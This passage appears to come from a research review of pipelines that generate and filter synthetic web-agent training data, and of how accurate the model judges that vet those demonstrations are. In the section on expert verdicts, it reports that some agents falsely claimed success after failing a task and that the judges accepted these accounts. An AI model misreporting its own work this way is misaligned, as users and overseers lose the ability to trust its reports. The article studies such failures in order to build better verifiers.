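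Gandhi and Neubig ran the pipeline on 20 pages from each of WebArena's five main sites. They kept 9,504 of 26,749 trajectories, averaging about four actions each, at a total cost of about $976, or ten cents per kept trajectory. Training on the kept trajectories raised Qwen2.5-7B's WebArena success rate from 8.3% to 21.7%. Training the same model on NNetNav's data raised it to 18.8%, or about 24 fewer tasks. The NNetNav-trained model did better on the code-hosting site, at 19.9% compared with 15.3%, and NNetNav's data contain a disproportionate number of tasks from that site.

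Go-Browse, like NNetNav, collected its training data on the WebArena sites used for testing. On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, the Go-Browse student completed 16 of 300 tasks (5.33%), the NNetNav student completed 12, and GPT-4o mini completed 28. GPT-4o mini had scored between the two students on WebArena, at 19.3%.

### Menus, forum links and an unwanted comment

*AutoSurfer*, by Faisal, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, is even more methodical. It keeps a queue of pages, each stored with the actions that lead to it. On each page, GPT-4.1 lists the simple things a user could do, and the pipeline tries them. If a click moderately changes the page's appearance without leaving the page, the pipeline treats the change as an opened menu and looks for new options. Clicking a profile name and then "Settings", for example, becomes one two-step task.

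The pipeline also separates fixed elements from dynamic ones. On a forum, the search box is fixed, while the links to discussions are dynamic because they depend on what people have posted. The pipeline tries to cover all the fixed elements but samples at most two dynamic ones, because these mostly lead to similar pages. It doesn't repeat functions it found on earlier pages, and it skips logins, payments and changes to accounts.

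GPT-4.1 then joins connected actions into longer tasks and scores each from 1 to 5 for completeness. A task that scores at least 3 goes to an agent, which attempts it again with the original actions as hints. These hints guide the agent as tutorials do in AgentTrek, but the pipeline generates them itself.

The second attempt can remove many unnecessary steps. When the task was to view all the comments on a post about a leaked Spider-Man image, the explorer had searched for the post, edited it, commented on it and commented on a reply. The second attempt consisted only of searching for the post and reading it. On the forum site, students trained on the original explorations completed 3 of 26 tasks, while students trained on the new attempts completed 9. Faisal and colleagues point out that the explorers also never scroll, so scrolling appears only in the second attempts.

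The pipeline drops a task if the agent takes more than 30 steps or concludes that it has failed. No separate judge checks the second attempt, so a trajectory enters the training data when the agent wrongly concludes that it has succeeded.

Faisal and colleagues tested their students on 194 tasks from four WebArena sites. After training on all four sites, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 47 tasks (24.23%), three fewer than GPT-4.1. Separate models for each site completed 46 in total. SynthAgent, the pipeline in *Adapting Web Agents with Synthetic Supervision* (2025), produced a student that completed 38, and the student trained with Explorer's method completed nine. The untrained model's reported rate of 9.36% probably comes from a different test, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 194.

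*SynWeaver*, from August 2026, also explores each site before writing tasks and trajectories together, again to avoid tasks that the site can't support.

### Two agents and a ledger

Longer tasks need more supervision during the attempt. For FaraGen, a pipeline from Microsoft, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, divided the work between two agents. The Orchestrator makes a plan and gives instructions, and the WebSurfer looks at the page and acts. After every action, the Orchestrator fills in a short record, called a ledger, with five entries:

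- whether the next action would be irreversible or reveal personal information
- whether the task is complete
- whether the last action had its intended effect
- whether the WebSurfer is repeating itself
- what it should do next

In the fax machine example, a click on "Add to Cart" that left the cart empty would count as unsuccessful, and the Orchestrator would have the WebSurfer try again. Loops are common in long tasks. The pipeline removed up to 25% of completed shopping-list trajectories because the agent had looped for more than three consecutive steps, compared with 7.5% of those for single items.

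The first entry, which overrides all the others, marks what Awadallah and colleagues call a critical point, such as the moment before a purchase. At a critical point, the software disables every action except stopping, so the WebSurfer has to reason about why it should stop, and the student can learn from that reasoning. However, the student gets no practice with anything past that point.

About 67% of the tasks come from agents that explore random sites, as Explorer does. Another 28% come from pages chosen for a particular skill. For example, a film's page on a ticketing site becomes a request for two tickets at a named New York cinema. The rest are variations on existing tasks. For the chosen pages, a model keeps only tasks that are specific, useful, possible without a login and easy to check. Without these rules, up to 29% of the proposed tasks were impossible or uncheckable, such as booking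 a flight with no destination given.

Several models then judge whether the outcome matches the original task. The pass rates vary enormously:

| Source of tasks | Attempts that passed (%) | Average actions | Trajectories used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, addresses from ClueWeb22 | 43 | 5.1 | 80,800 |
| Exploration, addresses from Tranco | 16 | 6.2 | 20,700 |
| Shopping for one item | 9 | 10.2 | 3,600 |
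| The same, with BrowserBase | 35 | 11.3 | 2,600 |
| Flights | 3 | 21.3 | 1,700 |
| The same, with BrowserBase | 11 | 25.2 | 1,000 or fewer |
| Shopping lists of 3 to 7 items | 21 | 50.6 | 1,700 |

ClueWeb22 and Tranco are public lists of web addresses. Tranco has more company home pages, which offer less to do. Using BrowserBase, a commercial service that runs browsers in the cloud, nearly quadrupled the pass rate for shopping, which suggests that many of the failures came from problems with the browser's access to the site rather than from the agent's decisions.

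At a pass rate of 3%, one good flight trajectory takes about 33 attempts. This helps explain why exploration supplied about 70% of the 145,000 training trajectories, most of them a few actions long. The full dataset covers about 70,000 domains and cost roughly $1 per trajectory, almost four times Explorer's cost per trajectory.

The student, Fara-7B, is a single model that works from screenshots alone, while its teachers also received the accessibility tree. It completed 73.5% of WebVoyager tasks and 34.1% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. On WebVoyager, it took about half as many steps as UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model of similar size.

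*Fara-1.5* (2026) describes Microsoft's successor pipeline, which addresses several of these weaknesses. A new solver based on GPT-5.4 completes 83% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, 16 points more than the old team of agents. For activities that normally require a login, the researchers built six replica sites where the agent can send emails or book flights. Each trajectory must pass three judges, which check correctness, efficiency and respect for critical points. The efficiency judge is useful because a trajectory can reach the right result by a clumsy route, as Su and colleagues found with their relabelled data.

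### What 203,238 trajectories amount to

In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) attempted one task on each of 203,238 websites, more than any of the other pipelines. They took addresses from Common Crawl and removed dead links, pages with little content, and sites that appear in the benchmarks. They then checked each address again from their own machines, because a site that is open to the public may still block data centres. Up to 300 browsers ran at once. Each took the next address from a shared queue when it was free, so one slow page didn't hold up the other browsers.

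For each page, Qwen3-VL-235B proposes three tasks, reconsiders them and picks the one most likely to work. Unlike InSTA's model, it has the page's screenshot and accessibility tree, so it can base the task on the page's contents. The prompt rules out tasks that involve registration, login or payment. An agent then attempts the task by repeatedly planning, acting and checking.

The headline figure includes failed attempts. The pipeline first discards trajectories that don't end with a proper finishing action. Qwen3-VL-235B then judges the rest from the task and the last three screenshots, which may not show whether the agent met a condition earlier. About 30% of the steps remain, or roughly 600,000 by the researchers' count. If the remaining trajectories are of average length, they number between 60,000 and 70,000, fewer than Explorer's 94,000. Training used only 200,000 steps, equivalent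 to about 20,000 trajectories, after another model had rewritten the reasoning in a uniform style.

The data raised Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 25.7% to 33.3%, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 29.3% to 38.0%, with an automatic judge in both cases. Tang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on less thoroughly cleaned data:

| Training data | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 |
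| Raw trajectories | 24.0 |
| Only those with a proper ending | 27.0 |
| Only those the judge accepted | 29.0 |
| Both filters | 31.0 |
| Both filters and rewritten reasoning | 33.3 |

The data gave no benefit without cleaning. Adjacent rows differ by only five to nine tasks out of 300, so the individual steps are uncertain, but the overall trend is convincing.

Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of websites. As evidence, they report that the same model's step accuracy on a version of Mind2Web with screenshots was 41.3% after training on BrowserForge's data and 32.7% after training on other public web trajectories. The untrained model scored 38.2% in the main results, so the other data apparently made it worse. But BrowserForge's data also has uniform, rewritten reasoning, which added 2.3 points on Online-Mind2Web, and the comparison can't separate this effect from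 that of variety.

The trained agent also often gets stuck repeating actions. In a sample of 100 attempts by the smaller model, 29 included clicking the same spot at least four times with no effect, 22 included going back repeatedly, and 20 ended in a long run of scrolling. Tang and colleagues describe a prompt built around the current screenshot. If it includes no record of past actions, the agent cannot detect that it has just tried the same click. Only 11 of the 100 attempts finished properly, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 33.3% unless the judge also accepted some attempts that did not finish properly.

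The table compares the pipelines. For InSTA, it describes the later version.

| Pipeline | Where the task comes from | Who acts | Who judges | Sites | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | An opened page, with revisions after every action | A multimodal model | A verifier model | 49,000 addresses | 94,000 kept |
| InSTA | The site's address alone | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | 150,000 | About 10,500 kept |
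| Go-Browse | Agents exploring each page | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 5, self-hosted | 9,504 kept |
| FaraGen | Mostly exploration, plus chosen pages and variations on existing tasks | Orchestrator and WebSurfer | Several models | About 70,000 domains | 145,000 kept |
| AutoSurfer | Actions found by a systematic search of the site | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, with no separate final judge | 4, self-hosted | At most about 1,000 per site |
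| BrowserForge | An opened page, best of three proposals | A multimodal model | A rule, then Qwen3-VL-235B | 203,238 | 203,238 attempted, about 30% of steps kept |

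## How many demonstrations are wrong, and does filtering catch them?

Most of the pipelines above keep the trajectories that a judge accepts, but judges make mistakes. In a 2025 test of 12 judges, at least 30% of the trajectories each judge accepted were failures according to experts. Successful trajectories can also contain many useless or mistaken steps, which a single verdict on the whole trajectory doesn't remove.

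### Four kinds of fault

Some demonstrations go wrong because the site can't support the task. In *SynthAgent*, Wang, Liang and colleagues describe a task to sort a shop's search results for "vitamin supplements" by price, but the page never opened the subcategory that the task relied on. An agent given an impossible task may keep searching or settle for something similar, and neither is a good example of how to follow the instruction.

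In other demonstrations, the task can be done but the instruction doesn't match the actions. *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is prone to this because its agent revises the task after every step. In one of the paper's examples, the task starts as finding the day's deals on Amazon and ends as checking out with a particular Wi-Fi router. If the agent looks at several other deals on the way, those clicks stay in the recording, and the student learns to make them even when the instruction is only to buy the router.

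Agents also wander and repeat themselves. In a second case from Wang, Liang and colleagues, the agent had to find the cheapest product in a shop's electronics category. The sorting control didn't respond, and the agent spent 19 steps trying to use it.

Finally, a judge can mistake a failure for a success. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped without buying them. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal and marked the attempt as a success.

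### How errors get past a good judge

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds at 400 of them. A judge accepts 85% of the successes and 15% of the failures, which sounds fairly accurate. It lets through 340 successes and 90 failures, so about 21% of the 430 demonstrations are wrong. In general, the share of wrong demonstrations is

(1 − q) b / (q a + (1 − q) b)

where q is the share of attempts that succeed, a is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and b is the share of failures that it accepts.

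The result depends heavily on q. If the tasks are harder and the agent succeeds at only 100 of its 1,000 attempts, the same judge lets through 85 successes and 135 failures, so 61% of the filtered data is wrong. A judge's errors therefore leave the largest share of wrong data on the long tasks that agents find hardest.

A low pass rate limits how lenient the judges can have been. The judges in Awadallah and colleagues' pipeline passed 3% of the flight attempts, so they can't have accepted more than about 3% of the failures. But if only 2% of the attempts really succeeded, at least a third of the accepted ones would be wrong.

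### Eight correct actions and an unsaved change

Xu and colleagues published the full prompt for AgentTrek's judge, and its definition of success is loose. The judge should accept an attempt if the agent:

- takes more than eight correct actions
- completes one of two sub-tasks, such as updating a name but not a birthday
- does most things right but forgets to save the change
- writes a review but doesn't post it
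- comes close to the goal and then keeps repeating failed actions

Some of this leniency has practical reasons. The agent was working on live websites, where posting a review has consequences, and the prompt doesn't require the last step of printing because there was no printer. Under the prompt's stricter rules, an agent fails if it gets stuck at the login page or starts looping before it gets close to the goal.

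To test the judge, Xu and colleagues reviewed 1,081 trajectories and built a validation set of 558, with written reasons for each human verdict. GPT-4o's verdicts matched the human ones 84% of the time. The researchers report that it was often stricter than the human reviewers and conclude that it filters conservatively.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the prompt. A reviewer who expected both the name and the birthday to change would reject attempts that the prompt tells GPT-4o to accept. Either such attempts were rare or the reviewers were lenient too. The 84% therefore measures how well the judge matched these reviewers, not how often the demonstrations do what their instructions ask.

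The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many accepted attempts were wrong by the reviewers' standard. If the judge was stricter than the reviewers, more than half of the disagreements were cases where it rejected an attempt they accepted. Wrongly accepted attempts would then be less than 8% of the total. The judge accepted about 40% of all attempts, so less than a fifth of the accepted ones would be wrong. The share would be higher by the standard of a user who also wanted the birthday changed.

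Leniency about the last step is particularly harmful for training. A student that imitates a trajectory with an unsaved change learns to finish without clicking "Save", and the user gets nothing from the earlier steps. Similarly, Pahuja and colleagues told Explorer's verifier to accept trajectories that are complete except for the final login and payment. This is a sensible precaution on live shops, but one of their example instructions is to purchase a three-seat sofa from IKEA, and a demonstration of that task would stop before the purchase.

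### What experts think of the verdicts

Lù and colleagues compared judges with six web-agent researchers, who labelled 1,302 trajectories from four models on five benchmarks. A second annotator relabelled one agent's WebArena trajectories and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time.

The main measure was precision, the share of accepted trajectories that the experts also considered successful. The best judge, which used GPT-4o, reached 69.8%. The judge from NNetNav, whose prompt is lenient about partly completed tasks, reached 52.5%, so nearly half of the trajectories it accepted were failures.

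Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so the WebArena results are the easiest to compare with the calculation above. According to the experts, the four agents completed between 22% and 55% of those tasks, or about 38% on average. About 30% of the trajectories that the GPT-4o judge accepted were wrong, as were about 46% of those that NNetNav's judge accepted. Both shares are higher than the hypothetical judge's 21%.

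The 46% is better evidence about the judge than about NNetNav's own dataset. That dataset is probably cleaner than the figure implies, because its instructions were written after the actions and should match them more often than benchmark tasks do.

Many of the errors came from the judge believing the agent. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, which also convinced the judge. AgentTrek's judge would struggle to catch such errors because it receives the agent's reasoning and actions but not the pages.

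Showing a judge more of the page doesn't necessarily help. GPT-4o mini's precision as a judge was 64.5% with the final screenshot, 61.5% with the final accessibility tree, and 62.1% with both. Only about 7% of its warnings about side effects, such as buying products the user hadn't requested, were correct.

### A tendency to agree

Judges also accept too many failed trajectories when they don't have the agent's own account. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave judges only the actions and screenshots, and called their leniency "agreement bias". They tested 14 judges, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning, on about 1,300 trajectories from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with tasks that involve images. The correct verdicts came from programs that check the final state, some of which the researchers had first corrected.

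The judges recognised most successes, but the share of failures they caught ranged from 34% for Gemini 2.5 Lite to 78% for GPT-5. Eight of the 14 judges caught less than 60%. This bias toward accepting failures was worse for weaker judges and for trajectories from stronger agents, perhaps because a strong agent's failures look more like successes. Using a judge from a different model family than the agent didn't solve the problem.

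The verdicts a judge can choose from also affect how many failures it catches. On VisualWebArena, a judge caught 47% of failures when it could choose between success, partial success and failure, but only 36% when it had to choose between success and failure. AgentTrek's judge had only the latter two options.

Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict raised the rate only from 47% to 48%. Voting works when each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. On failed VisualWebArena trajectories, a single verdict was correct only about 48% of the time, so the majority was usually no better.

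Andrade and colleagues found that it helps to have the judge first describe what a good attempt would involve, based only on the task and the opening screenshot. The judge then evaluates the trajectory with this description in its prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of failures caught rose from 55% to 76%, while the share of successes accepted fell from 94% to 88%.

Losing some of those successes may not hurt a training set. In one example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind searched for the product and bought the first result without sorting by price. The benchmark's program accepted this because the first result happened to be the cheapest, but the stricter judge rejected it. As a demonstration, the attempt would have taught the student to buy the first result without checking prices.

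### Stricter judges in 2026

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed the idea of a standard set in advance into a much larger system, the Universal Verifier. In outline, it works as follows:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It hasn't yet received the trajectory, so it can't fit the criteria to what the agent did.
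2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones.
3. It scores each criterion. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot counts.
4. It looks separately for side effects, such as an extra item in the cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Rosset and colleagues tested their system on two sets of trajectories from Fara-7B, the agent that Awadallah and colleagues trained. On the first set, it accepted 1% of failed trajectories, compared with 45% for WebVoyager's judge and 22% for WebJudge. On the second, the rates were 8%, 60% and 40%. The second set is the better test because the researchers had refined their system on the first.

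A stronger model makes an old judge stricter but not much more accurate. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge cut the share of failures it accepted in the first set from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%. The Universal Verifier also rejects about a third of successes.

Human verdicts can be wrong, so agreement with them, including AgentTrek's 84%, is an imperfect measure of a judge. On the second set, annotators gave their own verdicts and then read the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They then changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because they noticed something they had missed. Rosset and colleagues also examined 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful, and considered eight of them failures.

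The table applies the formula above to several judges, assuming 40% of attempts succeed. The first two columns of figures come from different sets of trajectories, so the table isn't a ranking of the judges.

| Judge | Successes accepted (%) | Failures accepted (%) | Wrong share of the kept data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical judge | 85 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 45 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard written first | 88 | 24 | 29 |
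| GPT-5 | 86 | 22 | 28 |
| GPT-5, standard written first | 85 | 13 | 19 |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, first set | 76 | 45 | 47 |
| Universal Verifier, first set | 68 | 1 | 2 |
| Universal Verifier, second set | 69 | 8 | 15 |

For training data, rejecting a good attempt usually does less harm than accepting a bad one. At the acceptance rates from the first set, the Universal Verifier would keep 272 correct demonstrations and 6 wrong ones from 1,000 attempts, while the hypothetical judge would keep 340 correct ones and 90 wrong ones. Using the Universal Verifier would therefore require 25% more attempts per correct demonstration but remove nearly all of the errors.

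*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that doesn't only read a recording but also reruns the trajectory and checks the result itself. For example, it could open the cart to see whether the cereal is still there. This suits a self-hosted site that researchers can reset, but on a live shop a second run might place a second order.

### Repairing the task and the recording

Judges can only choose among the attempts they receive. SynthAgent tries to improve those attempts by repairing the task while the agent works and cleaning up the recording afterwards.

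It begins by exploring the site. GPT-4.1 sorts the buttons, links and fields on each page by function, into about six categories on average. On a shopping site, these might include search and filters, the cart, and account management. The pipeline tries up to two new elements from each category, so that it doesn't spend all its time on a long list of product links. As in OS-Genesis, the model then proposes a larger task based on the page before and after each action, and some of these tasks may be impossible.

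The pipeline deals with these tasks during the attempt. It changes the task only when one of three problems occurs:

- the page lacks something that the task refers to
- the task leaves out a necessary detail, such as a username
- the agent is stuck, meaning that three actions in a row had no effect or that it has gone through the same loop twice

The model then fills in the missing detail or simplifies the task, keeping it as close to the original as it can. In the vitamin example, the new task was to find the cheapest product in the "Health & Household" category. The model revises the task about twice per trajectory.

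Repairing a task creates a new mismatch, because the agent took its earlier steps for the old task. After the attempt ends, GPT-4.1 reads the whole trajectory with the final task. It can delete steps, swap two steps that don't affect each other, discard the trajectory or leave it unchanged. It left 58.6% of trajectories unchanged, deleted steps from 39.3%, reordered steps in 1.7% and discarded 0.4%. In the electronics example, it removed some scrolling and the 19 attempts to sort, which left nine steps.

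The clean-up may also hide failures. GPT-4.1 judged that 73.8% of the trajectories completed their tasks without the clean-up and 96.5% with it. But the clean-up never reopens the website, so it can't complete a task that the agent left unfinished. Part of the improvement is legitimate, since deleting useless steps brings some trajectories back under the 30-step limit. The share that GPT-4.1 judged to be outright failures also fell, from 17.0% to 3.5%, even though the clean-up discarded hardly any trajectories. Deleting a failed click can also delete the evidence that something went wrong. For instance, the cleaned electronics trajectory ends with the cheapest product on a page where the sorting control may never have worked.

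### SynthAgent against its rivals

Wang, Liang and colleagues compared SynthAgent with three other methods, which they rebuilt with GPT-4.1. One, Self-Instruct, has a model write tasks from a few examples without exploring the site. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-30B rated samples of the data from 0 to 100, and the table gives their average ratings.

| Pipeline | Task quality | Trajectory quality |
|---|---|---|
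| Self-Instruct | 51.8 | 45.7 |
| OS-Genesis | 50.2 | 55.6 |
| Explorer | 72.0 | 43.5 |
| SynthAgent | 71.5 | 83.4 |

Explorer's tasks scored as high as SynthAgent's, but its trajectories scored lowest. This fits the idea that constant revision produces sensible tasks but muddled trajectories. The size of SynthAgent's lead is less certain, because all the ratings came from models. GPT-4.1, which had also cleaned SynthAgent's trajectories, gave them 92.5, while Qwen gave them 75.0.

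The researchers then trained two models on up to 500 trajectories per site and tested them on 226 WebArena tasks:

| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.80 | 8.85 |
| Self-Instruct | 11.50 | 13.33 |
| OS-Genesis | 13.27 | 14.60 |
| Explorer | 4.44 | 4.96 |
| SynthAgent | 20.80 | 17.26 |
| GPT-4.1's attempts at WebArena's own tasks | 16.37 | 23.45 |

With SynthAgent's data, Qwen completed 47 tasks, 17 more than with OS-Genesis. UI-TARS completed only six more with SynthAgent's data than with OS-Genesis. Qwen also did better when trained on synthetic tasks than when trained on the test tasks, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. GPT-4.1 completes only about 25% of the WebArena tasks, so many of its attempts at the test tasks must have failed. If those failures stayed in the training set, they could explain why Qwen scored lower when trained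 on the test tasks.

Qwen also improved on websites that SynthAgent had never explored. On Online-Mind2Web, its average score from three judges rose from 14.3% before training to 23.6% with SynthAgent, compared with 16.6% with OS-Genesis.

Explorer's result is the strangest, since its data made both models worse. Wang, Liang and colleagues blame Explorer's constant task revisions. Their version revised the task 8.6 times per trajectory, and 68.3% of its trajectories reached the 30-step limit without finishing. When describing this version, they don't say whether they removed the unfinished trajectories before training, but they probably didn't. Their explanation for the low scores makes sense only if the models trained on those trajectories, and their dataset averages 20.5 steps per trajectory, compared with 7.7 for the successful trajectories in the original Explorer data.

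The comparison may leave out an important part of Explorer, its filtering. The original pipeline had a verifier that rejected 46% of attempts, and Pahuja and colleagues also removed trajectories with more than two scrolls before training. With that data, success rates on 83 live-site tasks rose from 14.5% to 19.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 2.4% to 18.1% for the smaller Phi-3.5V. The original also worked only on pages that need no login, so its competitors had to add logins for WebArena. The scores for UI-TARS with Explorer's data fit 141 tasks instead of 226, so that test may have been incomplete. The results are evidence against training on unfinished trajectories, but they don't show that the original Explorer harms models trained on its data.

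The researchers also removed SynthAgent's components one at a time and retrained Qwen:

| Version | Success rate (%) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 20.80 | 47 |
| Without sorting elements into categories | 17.26 | 39 |
| Without cleaning up trajectories | 16.81 | 38 |
| Without repairing tasks | 15.93 | 36 |
| Without repair or clean-up | 15.93 | 36 |

Clean-up alone gave no benefit and repair alone added only two tasks, but together they added 11. This would make sense if clean-up mainly removes the leftovers of repaired tasks. With 226 tasks, though, a difference of two or three could be chance, and even 11 leaves some doubt.

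### Keeping the good steps

Supervised fine-tuning works step by step, so a pipeline can also filter step by step. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) did this with trajectories from OpenAI's computer-use model. The model made 16 attempts at each of 1,326 tasks on live websites, and GPT-4o accepted 13,338 of about 21,000 attempts. The accepted attempts contain 267,000 steps.

A second model, o4-mini, then graded every step from 0 to 10. It received the task, the actions so far and the screen, with an enlarged view of where the agent acted. It judged whether the action helped, proposed three alternatives, and lowered the grade if one was clearly better. For example, scrolling lost points if the answer was already on the screen.

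Steps with a grade of 5 or less stay in the recording, but the student doesn't learn to imitate them. The loss becomes

L = − [ m₁ log π(a₁ | g, h₁, o₁) + … + mₙ log π(aₙ | g, hₙ, oₙ) ]

where mₜ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. In the fax machine example from the start, the four terms were 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 0.01. If the second command had been a mistaken click on "Add to Compare", its term would drop out and leave 0.34. The mistake would still appear in the history for the third step, so the student would get practice in recovering from it without learning to make it. SynthAgent's clean-up deletes bad steps from the history as well, which makes for a tidier demonstration but removes this practice.

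In a comparison on ten WebVoyager sites, only 46,000 of the 97,000 steps in the accepted trajectories passed the grader. A student trained on all 97,000 steps completed 29.9% of tasks, while one trained on only the 46,000 that passed completed 39.6%. Training on only the passing steps also raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web, from 12.0% to 17.0% for a 7-billion-parameter student and from 14.5% to 23.8% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

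Removing the lowest-graded steps gave most of the improvement, and stricter filtering added little. When He and colleagues kept the amount of data constant and varied the minimum grade, the WebVoyager success rate rose from 29.7% with a cutoff of 2 to 40.2% with a cutoff of 4. Cutoffs of 5, 6 and 8 gave between 41.3% and 43.3%.

The grader, o4-mini, also makes mistakes. The researchers graded 100 steps by hand and agreed with it on 73. They considered 52 of the steps good. The grader passed 47 steps, 36 of which the researchers considered good, so filtering reduced the share of wrong steps from 48% to about 23%. Many of the good steps it rejected were exploratory, and people tend to excuse those.

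The share of bad steps is probably not half in every dataset. WebSTAR's trajectories averaged about 20 steps and could run to 100, which leaves a lot of room for wasted steps. Go-Browse's average about four, so they probably contain fewer.

Grading every step is expensive, so the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate o4-mini's grades. They describe its quality as comparable, and with the larger student the two graders were about equal. With the small student, filtering with o4-mini gave a WebVoyager success rate of 38.4%, compared with 35.4% for the cheaper grader and 27.0% without step filtering.

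Reasoning traces also need checking, especially when a model writes them after the fact, as in NNetNav. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *CoT-Factory* that a trace can make the recorded action seem very likely and still contain wrong arithmetic or a misreading of the situation. Their pipeline splits each trace into problems and plans, and a model checks each problem and plan against the history. If no trace passes in eight attempts, the student still sees the action, but the loss excludes the unverified reasoning.

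Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with command-line tasks, not websites. There, the checked traces raised Qwen3.5-4B's average success rate by 8.6 points to 27.0%, close to the 28.5% it reached with the teacher's original reasoning. But its score fell on GAIA, a set of research questions, because the model sometimes failed to submit a final answer. The researchers traced this to a bias in the synthetic data that the step-by-step checks hadn't caught.

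## Which tasks and websites do the data miss?

A judge that removes bad demonstrations can't add ones the pipeline never collected. The data may lack certain websites, such as banking sites. They may include a website but lack some of its tasks, such as returning a purchase. Or they may include a task but lack situations that can arise during it, such as a product that has sold out or a button that doesn't respond. Good coverage of one kind doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a pipeline that records one task on each of 200,000 sites covers many websites but very little of what users can do on each one.

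### What each source leaves out

Tutorials cover the tasks that people bother to explain. Ou and colleagues compared Synatra's tasks from wikiHow articles with its tasks from saved web pages. They converted the wording of each task into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and plotted the vectors on a flat map using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. The tasks from web pages covered more of the map. The researchers suggest that people prefer to write tutorials about the most important areas, while a sample of web pages reflects the internet more objectively. The comparison is rough, because t-SNE distorts distances and the researchers didn't measure the difference.

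In a second map, of accessibility trees, the pages invented for the tutorials overlapped heavily with real pages. Tutorials therefore seem to restrict the range of tasks more than the range of pages.

Pahuja and colleagues point out that tutorial-based data contain few information-seeking tasks. One task in their dataset is to view the seven-day forecast for Toronto, and hardly anyone would write an article about that. Like Murty and colleagues, they object to basing tasks on a site's home page. *AutoSurfer* raises the same objection to Explorer, which bases its first task on the home page.

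Exploration can go deeper, but an agent that clicks at random may never open the right menu. *SynWeaver* reports that replacing its map of each website with a random walk lowered the student's success rate by 4.42 points. The scores are consistent with a test of 226 tasks, so the loss would be about ten tasks.

All of these sources also go out of date. When Murty and colleagues tested their students on WebVoyager, they left out the Google Flights and Booking tasks because these were no longer feasible, cutting the benchmark from 643 tasks to 557. An old tutorial can make a replay fail, as with the restaurant booking for last April. An old recording is less of a problem for training because its clicks still match its pages, though the student learns about a version of the site that no longer exists.

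### Where collection on live sites stops

Explorer's agent is told to stop at a login page, a payment request or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from software). Murty and colleagues prohibited logging in and submitting content on live sites. These precautions are sensible, but they remove whole categories of task from the data. Pahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data for sites that require a login.

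The restrictions don't always show in the instructions. One of Explorer's tasks is to find a concert on Eventbrite, save it and share it on Twitter. Saving and sharing normally require accounts, and Explorer's verifier accepts a trajectory that lacks only the final login. The demonstration therefore probably ends at a login page, without showing the student a saved event or a published post.

*Fara-1.5* describes the same gap in Microsoft's earlier data, which had no examples of a successful login, a confirmed purchase or a sent message. The newer pipeline fills part of this gap with six replica sites for email, calendars, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. To build each site, people first record themselves using the original service. A coding agent then writes a copy with its own database, and people review it, usually three to five times, until it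 matches the recordings. The software can then check a task such as sending an email by comparing the database before and after.

Tasks that change something on a website therefore come mostly from self-hosted sites. Given the ban on live submissions, the forum posts and comments on code in NNetNav's data presumably come from WebArena's copies. A student model may practice posting, buying or deleting on only five or six sites, even if it practices searching on tens of thousands.

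### Interactions that hardly ever occur

Some types of action are also rare or missing. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 label the interactions required by 15,700 tasks from four sources, including WebArena and Mind2Web. Only 0.3% of the 52,000 labels involved dragging, and none involved drawing, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell.

Most of these were benchmark tasks, not synthetic demonstrations, but some synthetic pipelines can't record dragging at all. Explorer's agent can click, type, choose from a list, scroll, open a URL or search Google. About 57% of its recorded actions are clicks, 29% are scrolls, and less than 1% are choices from a list. BrowserForge supports more actions, but not dragging.

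Pham-Dinh and colleagues built 65 synthetic websites with 369 tasks and tested ten open-weight agents on them. Dragging was every agent's weakest skill, with an average success rate of 12.4%, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of skills. Agents trained for web or computer use succeeded at dragging 9.0% of the time, compared with 18.0% for general models. The researchers suggest that ordinary web training neglects rare actions, which is plausible, but the test had only 17 cases of dragging (11 sliders and 6 signatures), so the gap between specialized and general models amounts to one or two cases per agent. In 72% of the failures, the agent found the right slider or drawing area but went wrong during or just after the gesture.

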